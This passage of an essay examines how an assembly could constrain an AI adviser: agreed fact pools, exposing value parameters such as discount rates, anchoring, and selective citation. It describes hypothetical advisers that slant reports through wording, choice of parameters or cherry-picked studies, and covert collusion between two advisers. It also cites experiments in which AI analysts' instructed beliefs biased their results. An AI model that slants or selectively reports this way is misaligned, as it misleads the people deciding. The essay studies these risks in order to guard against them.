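Members also need to know which way the adviser leans, since otherwise they can't tell whether it is withholding good news or bad. And they have to be sceptical in practice. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser that had been wrong in every earlier conversation still persuaded people 48% of the time if they never learned whether its advice was right. They were persuaded no less often than people whose adviser had always been right. The disclosure argument also covers only omission, the rarest form of slant in *JANUS*. An adviser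 that reveals everything can still slant its answer through order and wording.

### A procedure for the six facts

The assembly can take many of these choices away from the adviser. Each step has a cost.

1. Opposed members build the fact pool, a fixed set of agreed facts from which the adviser must draw. Supporters nominate the first three facts and opponents the last three. Either side may challenge whether a fact is true, but neither may remove one for being unhelpful. The clerks have to check every nomination, and a side that wants delay can challenge them all. Equal numbers can also mislead. If 30 known facts favoured the project and only three counted against it, a list of three and three would make the evidence look balanced. Neither side has much reason to nominate a fact that embarrasses both, such as the existence of a cheaper project that would do the same job.

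2. The clerks write every fact in a fixed template, which they choose before they see the nominations. Results might take the form "Of [total], [number] did and [number] did not", and every sum of money might come with a comparison to the schools budget. This prevents "just 1%" and "decades", and it keeps the facts at similar lengths. The pilot results fit easily. The sixth fact doesn't, because its importance lies in a condition that a short template would cut. The clerks would have to make an exception for it, and every exception gives somebody a chance to choose the words.

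3. Where a fact has two natural wordings, members see both. They read that 7 pilots met their targets and 3 did not, and that the project would help 4 million people and leave 36 million without a direct benefit. This makes the list longer, and the added wording can introduce a slant of its own, since 36 million people who gain nothing may sound like victims. The assembly could instead show each wording to half the members and compare their votes. With 100 members in each half, however, it would reliably detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points. A gap as large as the one in the disease problem would be obvious, but a smaller one could still decide a close vote.

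4. A computer that the adviser doesn't control draws a separate random order for each member. The order may still affect how each member thinks, but nobody has chosen it, and the effects will tend to cancel out across 200 people. With a single random order for everyone, they would all push the same way. The cost is that some facts are easier to understand in sequence. A member who reads about the cost of stopping the project before learning what it costs to run may have to go back.

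5. A second adviser, from a different maker, says what is missing. The assembly asks it for the most important absent fact on each side. Suppose it reports that a neighbouring country abandoned a similar project after 12 years. Once the clerks have confirmed this, it becomes the seventh fact. Members can also ask the first adviser about it, and silence will now count against that adviser because they know the fact exists. But every round produces more facts to check, so the assembly has to stop somewhere, and the second adviser has its own choice of what to mention. If it secretly shares the first one's goal, its answer that nothing is missing will give members false confidence.

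After these steps, the first adviser has no choices left in presenting the facts, and a printed sheet would do the same job. An adviser is more useful when the pool is too large for members to read and they need help finding the facts that bear on a question, but then it again chooses which facts they see. Even if the clerks have checked every fact and a computer shuffles the order, an adviser that picks six facts from a pool of 60 has about 50 million possible selections, or 25.6 bits, for a single question. The assembly's 20 yes-or-no answers could carry at most 20 bits in total. The assembly could pay for two opposed advisers and have each pick three facts, so that neither controls the whole selection.

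## Allowing calculations: value judgements inside the numbers

Members who have read a good fact pool know what the project costs and whom it might help, but they still have to judge whether the benefit is worth the cost. An adviser that is allowed to calculate can answer that question with a single number. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the answer can depend mostly on a moral judgement that somebody made beforehand. A number used in the calculation to express such a judgement is called a value parameter.

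### A trillion dollars of harm, a century away

Suppose the project would prevent $1 trillion of harm in exactly 100 years. To compare that with money spent now, an economist converts it into a present value, the sum that would count as equally good today:

present value = $1 trillion / (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰.

Here *r* is the discount rate. At a rate of 3%, $103 next year counts the same as $100 now. Economists often set the rate with the Ramsey formula, which comes from the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

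*r* = δ + η*g*.

- δ (delta) is the weight on time itself. It is the percentage by which a person's wellbeing counts for less with each year that it lies in the future.
- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, so it measures how much richer people will become.
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

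| δ | η | *g* | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 billion |
| 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

The first two rows differ only in δ, but the present value is three-quarters lower in the second. At a δ of 0.1%, the wellbeing of someone alive in 100 years counts for about 90% as much as that of someone alive today, and at 1.5% it counts for about 23% as much. The member who thinks a life counts the same whenever it is lived would object to the second row if she knew this, but she can't see it in the $63 billion figure.

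The growth rate is a forecast, so evidence can improve it. δ is a moral judgement, and η is partly one. Researchers can estimate from people's behaviour how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer, but somebody still has to decide how public policy should weigh gains to richer and poorer people.

The top and bottom rows come from a real dispute. In 2006 a review of climate change for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for large and early cuts in emissions. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives Stern's preferred rate as 1.4%, and Dasgupta (2006) gives his δ as 0.1%. William Nordhaus, an American economist who built one of the first models linking climate and the economy, objected that "the Review's radical revision arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting". His own model at the time used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which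 give a rate of 5.5% if growth is 2%. The rate falls as growth slows later in that model, so applying 5.5% for a century overstates their disagreement.

They also disagreed about how to choose δ. Stern thought, on ethical grounds, that future wellbeing should count as much as present wellbeing, and his 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity doesn't survive. Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that the rate would match the returns investors earn. An adviser can use Stern's figures if its maker wants to build the project, or Nordhaus's if its maker opposes it, and clerks who recompute the total will find no mistake in either case.

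### How one government chose its numbers

The UK long used a discount rate of 3.5% for most public projects. This was the sum of a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1 multiplied by growth of 2%, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of η from 1.0 to 1.5 and adopts 1.0. An η of 1.5 would have raised the discount rate by one percentage point.

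At the Treasury's request, Freeman and Groom re-examined these numbers in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). They kept the extra 1% but treated it as an allowance for the ordinary risks of public projects, not for catastrophe. They also added an adjustment for rare economic disasters, which lowers the rate because money set aside now would be especially valuable in a much poorer future.

| Parameter | Old UK value | Range they consider plausible | Their recommendation |
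|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5% | 0 or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| *g* | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% |
| Rare disasters | 0% | −1% to 0% | −0.5% |

The formula gives 0% when every parameter is set to the end of its range that lowers the rate, and about 3.1% when every parameter is set to the other end. The trillion dollars keeps its full value at the lower rate but shrinks to $46 billion at the higher one. An adviser could cite the same official review to defend each choice behind either rate.

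Freeman and Groom's own values give a rate of 1.875%. They settle on 2% after comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other governments' practice, then add the 1% for project risk. The government has since lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). UK rates also fall for later decades. Replacing the old schedule, which HM Treasury describes, with the one Freeman and Groom recommend raises the present value of the trillion dollars from about $51 billion to about $78 billion.

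An adviser can't avoid the choice by reporting what experts think, because experts disagree about the method as well as the numbers. Freeman and Groom cite a 2018 survey in which economists said how much weight governments should give to justice towards future generations when setting a long-term rate, and how much to expected financial returns. On average, the economists gave justice 61.5% of the weight, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. A smaller group of philosophers gave it 78.5%.

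### Lives, incomes and the last year that counts

If the project would save lives, a calculation in dollars has to put a price on them. Economists usually estimate that price from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Richer people can pay more, so an adviser that uses local figures will value a life in a rich region above one in a poor region unless somebody tells it not to.

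Health economists often count quality-adjusted life years instead of lives. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health as a fraction. Saving a 20-year-old who would have 60 more healthy years counts five times as much as saving a 70-year-old who would have 12. Someone who counts lives would treat the two rescues as equal. Saving a person with a lasting illness also counts for less, since each year of that person's life counts as less than 1.

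Another parameter sets how much more a dollar counts when it goes to a poorer person. The UK guidance used an exponent of 1.3, so a pound counted about 2.5 times as much for someone with half the average income. Freeman and Groom would set this exponent and η to the same value, 1.25, because they express similar ideas, the first about people alive at the same time and the second about different generations. A member who wants strong weights for the poor today therefore has a reason to accept a high η too, which counts strongly against spending on people in the next century if they will be much richer. Leaving the weights out is also a value judgement, because it counts every pound equally, whoever receives it.

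The adviser also has to decide whose benefits to include. The project might help people in a neighbouring country, and counting only benefits to residents is a value judgement that excludes them. The project might also allow a million people to be born who otherwise would not exist, and philosophers disagree about whether creating a happy person counts as a benefit.

The result also depends on the year in which the calculation stops. Since 2018, UK present-value calculations have stopped at 125 years, and Freeman and Groom recommend a separate welfare analysis for anything later. If the project paid a fixed sum every year forever, starting in year 101, stopping at year 125 would discard about 71% of its present value at Stern's 1.4% discount rate, but only 26% at 5.5%. The cut-off therefore changes the result most for the members who care most about the distant future.

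Small chances of catastrophe can affect a project's value as much as δ does. For projects that protect society from severe disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, Freeman and Groom recommend rates that start at 1.5% and fall to 0.75%. On that schedule, $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $339 billion today, compared with $78 billion on the standard one. Whoever decides whether the assembly's project counts as disaster protection can therefore change its value more than fourfold while leaving δ and η the same.

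### How much evidence is enough?

Some value judgements don't appear in the formula. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People reasonably want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

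For a yes-or-no decision, the required strength has a simple formula. If approving a project that fails does harm *A*, and rejecting one that would have worked does harm *R*, a member should approve when the chance of success is above

*A* / (*A* + *R*).

If funding a bad project is as bad as missing a good one, the threshold for voting yes is a 50% chance that the project will work. If missing a good project is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%, and a member who thinks the project has a 30% chance of working should vote for it straight away. An adviser that reports only "the evidence is insufficient" has chosen a threshold for her.

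Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. This also makes sense because people use the same finding in decisions with very different stakes. The assembly should follow this advice where it can, because an adviser that reports "30%" lets each member apply her own threshold.

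Rudner had anticipated the reply. To report 30%, he said, a scientist must accept that 30% is the right figure, which is another hypothesis that might be mistaken. A defender of Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Heather Douglas's version of the argument, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is harder to answer, because she points to choices that researchers make before they have a probability to report. In one of her cases, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. The way researchers treat the borderline slides makes the chemical being tested look safer or more dangerous.

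The assembly's pilots could raise the same problem. Seven of the ten met their targets, but suppose a flood shut down one of the other three. If the adviser counts that pilot as a failure, the success rate is 70%, and if it leaves the pilot out, the rate is 78%. An analyst who mainly fears wasting money has a reason to count it as a failure. Reporting both rates would be enough for one such choice, but twelve choices would produce 4,096 versions of the final number, and the adviser would have to pick which to show.

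### AI analysts with opinions

AI systems already make these choices when they analyse data, and those choices can reflect an opinion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs. When the question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, for instance, they added a short pro-immigration paragraph to one group's instructions and a short anti-immigration paragraph to the other's. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any of them to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

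Agents with pro-immigration instructions tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, and agents with anti-immigration instructions tended to report the opposite. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. Opposing beliefs also produced different results on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

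Review did little to stop this. Across the four questions, 137 of 160 reports (86%) passed an AI check for major errors in method, and pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing sides. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields looked at 40 of the analyses, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of them. The reviewers often disagreed, so a pass from this panel is weak evidence of quality. But they saw about as much detail as readers of a published paper usually get, which is more than most assembly members would read.

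Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief alone. They ran about 5,000 analyses of three datasets and specified in advance which quantity to estimate. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference, while instructions to look for support made a large one. When the instructions openly encouraged trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis, the share that supported it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than under the most sceptical instructions. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses run under the encouraging instructions and 21% of those run under the sceptical ones, but the analyses it passed still leaned towards the result their instructions favoured.

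Fixing the quantity in advance probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Miao and colleagues also fixed it and still found similar gaps. A more likely reason is that their agents tried 100 models before reporting one, which gave the agents' beliefs more chances to affect the result. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap appeared as they saw results and decided what to try next, and it widened when they chose which model to report. The assembly could therefore make its adviser commit to an analysis before it sees any results. This would make the analysis somewhat less accurate when the data reveal a real problem with the plan, and the adviser would have to explain each later correction in a form the clerks can read.

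These experiments show that an opinion in an AI system's instructions can change its numbers without leaving an obvious mistake. None of the agents had to choose a discount rate, so the experiments don't show how an adviser would set δ.

### The first number

A calculation can also influence members who later reject it. Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls it one of the most widely replicated findings about human decisions. The number needn't be relevant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts a 2006 experiment in which legal professionals rolled two dice before recommending a sentence, and their recommendations moved towards the number rolled.

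An AI adviser's figure is a stronger anchor because people have a reason to take it seriously. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. Their final answers gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first judgement, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. Some of this influence is sensible, since a good system's estimate is evidence. But an assembly that hears "$249 billion" first may treat $150 billion as a cautious compromise, even though someone with a different δ would put the value at $63 billion.

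Anchors seem to influence people less when they come after the information people need. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint, people who saw the anchor first moved on average 51% of the way from the anchor to the truth, while those who saw it afterwards moved 68% of the way. The preprint's reported effect size doesn't fit these averages and their spread, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. The finding still suggests having members write down their own values before anyone shows them a total, which would be an easy precaution.

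### Values first, results second

The adviser can first hand over its model, its code and a list of every parameter, without any results. Members with opposing views then sort the list into forecasts, which the adviser may estimate, and value parameters, which the assembly sets. Few members will have a view about δ as a percentage, but members can answer a question like "How much should a person's wellbeing in 100 years count, compared with a person's today?", and the clerks can convert the answers. "The same" means a δ of zero, 61% means 0.5%, and 23% means 1.5%. The clerks have to word these questions carefully, because framing can also influence the answers.

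Only then does anyone run the code, over the whole range that members chose. With growth at 1.5%, the value today of preventing $1 trillion of harm in 100 years would be:

| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | $226 billion | $108 billion | $52 billion |
| δ = 0.5% | $138 billion | $66 billion | $32 billion |
| δ = 1.5% | $52 billion | $25 billion | $12 billion |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the project costs $60 billion, all due now. It is then worth its cost in four of the nine cells. An adviser allowed to choose a single cell to report could produce either verdict. It could also do so by choosing the table's range, because a table that stopped at a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1.5 would contain only the four favourable cells.

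Freeman and Groom argue against such tables, which economists call sensitivity analysis. They say a present value is an average over everything that might happen, so it is one number by definition. Varying the discount rate can count the same risk twice, and nobody has a clear rule for what to do with the results. They searched for evidence that the practice helps decision-makers and found none. They advise the Treasury to choose the best single rate and separately report the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness between generations directly.

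Most of this concerns uncertainty about facts, and they concede that disagreement about δ and η can't be averaged away. They still favour a single rate, because they think officials working on individual projects wouldn't know what to do with several and the Treasury is better placed to choose. In the imaginary case, the assembly is in the Treasury's position. The lack of a decision rule is a fair complaint, but members who have already written down their values do have a rule, since each can find the cell closest to her own answers and see whether its figure exceeds the cost. It would also help to include the undiscounted figures, which show the project's effects before anyone has weighted them.

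A table can vary only a few parameters at once. Six parameters with three values each would need 729 cells. Someone therefore has to choose which two or three matter most, and the assembly shouldn't leave that choice to the adviser.

A second team should redo the work. Rerunning the adviser's code will catch slips, but a machine can often do that as well. The team learns more if it starts from the question and the raw data and builds its own version before seeing the adviser's. AI makes this affordable, since each analysis by Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Miao and colleagues propose running many such analyses and measuring how unusual a reported result is among them. When they did this for the human teams' immigration results, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the possible analyses.

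But the second team can't consist only of AI agents. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) advises using models from at least two providers, because different models gave different results on the same task. That helps less if the models tend to make the same choices. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared two coding agents with human teams on one research question. One agent used the simplest standard method of fitting a line to data in 84% of its statistical models and the other in 60%, compared with 8% for the human teams. The human teams also made 32 modelling choices that neither agent made. Two AI systems could therefore agree and both miss an approach that a human economist would have tried.

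### What the table can't show

Somebody also chose the structure of the model that uses these parameters. For example, the formula *r* = δ + η*g* has no term for Freeman and Groom's disaster adjustment, so an assembly that carefully set δ, η and *g* would never have discussed it. With their recommended values, including the adjustment lowers the rate from 2.375% to 1.875% and raises the value of the trillion dollars from $96 billion to $156 billion.

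Value judgements can also move from the discount rate to the benefits. Freeman and Groom point out that any adjustment to the rate can be replaced by an adjustment to future benefits that has exactly the same effect on present value. The UK, for instance, has used a lower discount rate for health. They would replace it with the standard rate and a value of health that rises by about 2% a year, which makes almost no difference to the result. If the assembly insisted on 3.5%, a less honest adviser could assume that the benefits become 2.07% more valuable each year and get the same answer as with Stern's 1.4%. Members who looked only at the discount rate would think their choice had settled the matter.

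Such an assumption isn't always a trick. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, showed that a climate model can support conclusions like Stern's without his disputed discount rate. They accounted for scarce things like clean water becoming relatively more valuable as economies produce more goods like mobile phones. If a tenth of the trillion dollars of harm were losses of this kind, measured at today's relative prices, and their relative value rose by 2% a year, the total harm would be about $1.6 trillion. A model with a single kind of consumption leaves this out, and members could not discover the omission by changing δ or η in the table. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) illustrates the general problem with a finding by Bertran and colleagues that about a third of the 1,120 decisions they recovered from AI analyses fell outside their checklist. In one example it mentions, an unlisted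 decision changed the conclusion.

The formula also assumes that the assembly's decision won't affect growth. That is reasonable for a new road, but a project that takes 1% of national income every year might change how fast the country grows. For such projects, Freeman and Groom advise against relying on any standard rate and recommend a detailed analysis of who gains and loses. The adviser would then have to choose many more assumptions, which the assembly would need to examine.

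## Allowing citations: which sources are chosen and how they are shown

An adviser that has to defend an assumption, such as one about growth, can cite published research. Citations seem ideal to permit because they are short and anyone can look them up. They can persuade readers who open the source and judge its evidence, but they also make an answer look reliable to people who never open it, whatever the source contains.

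### Trust from citations that few people open

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tried to separate the two effects. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT, were at most three sentences long, and carried zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Each citation was a number that revealed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer, while others saw addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

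Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In an analysis that adjusted for age, education and other traits, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Together, these estimates imply that random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they did not test that difference across all the answers. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

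Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation number was enough to count as checking, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did this at least once. People reported less trust in the answers they checked, but this may be because they checked the answers they already doubted. Those whose check revealed a random web address did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

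*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence on false citations. In this experiment with 4,927 US adults, participants read AI-written search answers to nine questions on subjects such as inflation and gun control. Adding references increased their trust, and invalid or invented references increased it as much as genuine ones. However, the effect was clear for only three of the nine questions and was not detectable for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People may have firmer views on those subjects, or the experiment may have been too small to measure the effect for each question separately.

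Users also tended to prefer answers with more citations in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 12,000 votes from a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI search systems. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. These are correlations, so answers with many citations may have won because they were better in other ways.

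Researchers judging scientific answers behaved differently. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar website for questions about scientific literature, reports that the site's users clearly preferred citations that supported the claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 comparisons from that site, made by 102 researchers who could open the sources. The researchers favoured answers with fewer citations but more varied sources. The effects were small. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win when its lead in citation count was one standard deviation larger.

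Most of the assembly's 200 members will probably read citations more like the public than like these researchers. If the assembly relies on whoever feels doubtful to check citations, few will be checked, so it should assign particular people to do it.

The adviser could also explain its sources. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more, before and after seeing an explanation. One answer drew on better material than the other. Some explanations listed supporting passages, some linked each statement to a source, and some showed whether the answer left out important parts of the topic. Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Links for each statement caused the most switches from the worse answer to the better one (27, against 23 for lists of passages and 19 for notes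 on coverage). But six workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so these differences mean little.

Every explanation in that study was true, and many of the worse answers came with a notice that they had no traceable source. An adviser trying to steer the assembly would not include one. Some participants also ignored sources when they considered a question subjective, and some members will do the same when deciding how much a future family's claim counts.

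### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Invented sources are now fairly rare. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts directly to the companies' models. They found that 1–2% of the cited links were hallucinated.

A bigger problem was that only 30–46% of claims, depending on the system, had a supporting citation beside them. These percentages are of all claims, including those with no citation beside them, so they don't measure how often citations are wrong. Other pages cited in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in pages the system retrieved but didn't cite. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in anything the system retrieved, and these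 claims scored lowest for factual accuracy.

Estimates of how often a citation supports its claim vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40–68% in three AI search engines. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one benchmark on which systems scored 78–94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions and scoring methods, so the assembly can't assume any of these figures applies to its own adviser.

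### Five studies out of forty

Suppose 40 sound studies bear on whether projects like the assembly's succeed, and 25 are favourable and 15 are not. The adviser cites five, all favourable. The clerks read them and confirm that each one supports the adviser's claim, but members who see only these five will think all the research is favourable.

The list could have come about by chance. Of the 658,008 ways to choose five studies from 40, 53,130 include only favourable studies, so a random draw would produce such a list about 8% of the time.

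| Favourable studies among five drawn at random | Chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 2 or fewer | 26% |

How suspicious a member should be depends on what she thought beforehand. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that the adviser cites only favourable studies, and otherwise expects its choices to look like random draws. One all-favourable list raises that probability to 39%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. A second such list, on a separate question whose studies divide the same way, raises it to 89%, and a third to 99%. She has to count all the answers, though, not just the ones that caught her attention, because an adviser that drew at random would still produce one or two all-favourable lists over 20 questions like this.

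An adviser could avoid attention by including one unfavourable study in each list. A random draw contains at least four favourable studies 37% of the time, so five such lists in a row would be about as suspicious as two all-favourable lists in a row.

A good adviser should also cite the best studies rather than a random selection. If the five largest and most careful studies all favour the project, citing them is reasonable. A long run of favourable lists shows that the adviser isn't choosing at random, but it might be choosing for quality. To find out, the assembly has to decide what makes a study worth citing before it sees the adviser's choices.

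Existing systems routinely cite only a small share of the pages they find. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's searches returned an average of about 43 pages per prompt, and its answers cited about four. How a member words a question can also affect the answer. *DeepTRACE* reports that 55–95% of the answers from AI research agents were one-sided, and that GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers whether a question was framed for or against the same position. A member who asks why the project will succeed may therefore get five favourable studies, even if the adviser has no goal of its own.

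The choice of provider also affects which sources appear. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) examined about 366,000 citations from 12 models and found that 9% were to news outlets. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 32% from Google's and 29% from Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 23% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. Models from the same company cited similar outlets, while models from different companies often cited quite different ones. Amani and colleagues found a similar split in search results. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources for ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's results.

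Yang also reports a pronounced liberal bias. Left-leaning outlets received 15–26% of news citations, right-leaning ones received about 1% or less, and centrist ones received the rest. The classification depends on whether Democrats or Republicans share an outlet's stories on Twitter. The figures don't show what a fair share would be, since right-leaning outlets may publish less on the subjects people asked about. Most of the cited outlets had high quality ratings. Even so, an assembly member who asks for press coverage of the project may see very little from outlets her conservative colleagues read. Neither the leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets was significantly related to which answer users in this dataset preferred.

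### Institutions, dates and "consensus"

The adviser also chooses how to introduce each source. Suppose a famous university published a favourable study in 2009, and a little-known college published an unfavourable one in 2024. The adviser could write, "Researchers at a leading university found that such projects usually succeed, though another study disagrees." It could also write, "A 2009 study found that such projects usually succeed, but more recent work disagrees." Both sentences are true, but the first mentions prestige and leaves out the dates, and the second does the reverse.

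Jones and colleagues summarise decades of research showing that people rely more on a message when they believe its source is credible. Even a simple label can affect trust. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), comments labelled human-written received an average trust rating of 3.69, compared with 2.93 for those labelled AI-written. The evidence that dates matter is weaker. Hou and colleagues found no significant preference for older or newer sources among the researchers they studied. But those researchers saw the year of every citation, whereas an adviser could mention dates only when they help its case.

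Claims about agreement can work the same way. Li and Aral told some participants that a certain percentage of users had found the AI's information on a topic helpful. The percentages were random, but people trusted the answers less when the percentage was between 5 and 35 than when it was between 65 and 95. A claim that "experts agree" may have a similar effect, though this experiment didn't test it.

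If 25 studies favour the project and 15 do not, an adviser could truthfully say either that most studies favour it or that researchers disagree. Saying "the consensus favours the project" would be a stretch, but a fact-checker might allow it because "consensus" has no fixed threshold. The assembly can require the adviser to give the count instead. The count can also mislead, because studies are not always independent. If 12 of the 25 favourable studies reanalyse data from the same pilot, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 12. Counting them as one leaves 14 favourable studies against 15 unfavourable ones.

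### Fixing the search before seeing the results

Medical researchers face the same selection problem when they summarise the evidence for a treatment. They address it with systematic reviews, which try to find every relevant study by a method set out in advance. The assembly can use most of that method.

Supporters and opponents agree on which databases to search, which search terms to use and which studies to include before anyone runs the search, because a sensible-looking rule can change the result. Suppose there are 25 favourable studies and 15 unfavourable ones, and excluding those more than ten years old would leave 13 of each. There may be a good argument for that rule, but nobody should be able to propose it after seeing its effect. The adviser shouldn't write the rules at all, because it has probably read much of the literature already and could predict which rules would suit its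 maker.

The adviser can then apply the rule, as long as it lists every study it excludes and gives a reason for each. If the search returns 600 results and 40 qualify, the list will have 560 entries, most of them obvious exclusions. A second adviser from a different company can screen the same 600, and the clerks can concentrate on the cases where the two disagree. They should also check a few studies that both advisers excluded, in case the two made the same mistake.

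Next, the clerks check a random sample of the citations in the adviser's report. Suppose it contains 200, and 10% don't support their claims. A sample of 30 will include at least one bad citation about 97% of the time. If only 2% are bad, the sample will contain none of them more than half the time, so the clerks should also check every citation that could change the decision. These checks can't detect one-sided selection, so the list of exclusions matters too.

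Finally, the clerks hide the author, institution, outlet and date of each study for the first reading. Readers write down how strong they think the evidence is before they see these details. They do need the details eventually, because a study paid for by the company that would build the project deserves extra scrutiny, and an old one may describe outdated technology. Specialists will recognise some of the papers, so hiding the details works better for ordinary members than for the experts they consult.

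All of this takes far longer than reading the adviser's five citations. If a study takes an hour to read, five take an afternoon and 40 take a working week. Having all 200 members read everything would take 8,000 hours. The assembly could instead appoint a panel of four supporters and four opponents, and give each study to one reader from each side. That comes to 80 hours of reading, or ten for each panel member. Checking 30 citations at 20 minutes each adds ten hours for the clerks, and screening the search results adds more.

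An easier option is to have the clerks draw five of the 40 studies at random for everyone to read. This takes the choice away from the adviser, but the sample may not be representative. In about one sample in four, most of the studies would be unfavourable, even though most of the 40 favour the project. Members who read only five should therefore also see how many of the 40 are favourable and how many are unfavourable.

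## Allowing only what can be verified: proofs, code and forecasts

A panel can take 80 hours to check a literature review, because somebody has to read and judge every study. Other kinds of answer take much less work to check than to produce, and the assembly could limit its adviser to those.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Suppose the adviser has to find two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. Trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions. But anyone can check the answer "83 and 97" with a single multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a deceptive machine. If the two primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but finding them from their product is so hard that much of the world's encryption relies on that difficulty.

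A small change to the question can remove this advantage. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up its length, which was 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004, and the whole computation would have taken one computer about 85 years.

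The same difference affects what the assembly can check. If the adviser says that builders could finish the project for 10% less, it can supply the cheaper plan for engineers to price. If it says that no cheaper plan exists, it has no comparably simple evidence to supply. The article recommends that systems report a checkable lower bound alongside any plan, so that decision makers know how much better an undiscovered plan could be.

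### What a proof checker establishes

A formal proof is an argument written in a language so precise that a program can check every step. The program contains a short list of rules, such as the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". It accepts a line only if some rule produces it from earlier lines. In Lean, the system that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their mathematical results, a small core program does this checking. An AI system can use any method to search for a proof, because the core program checks the result.

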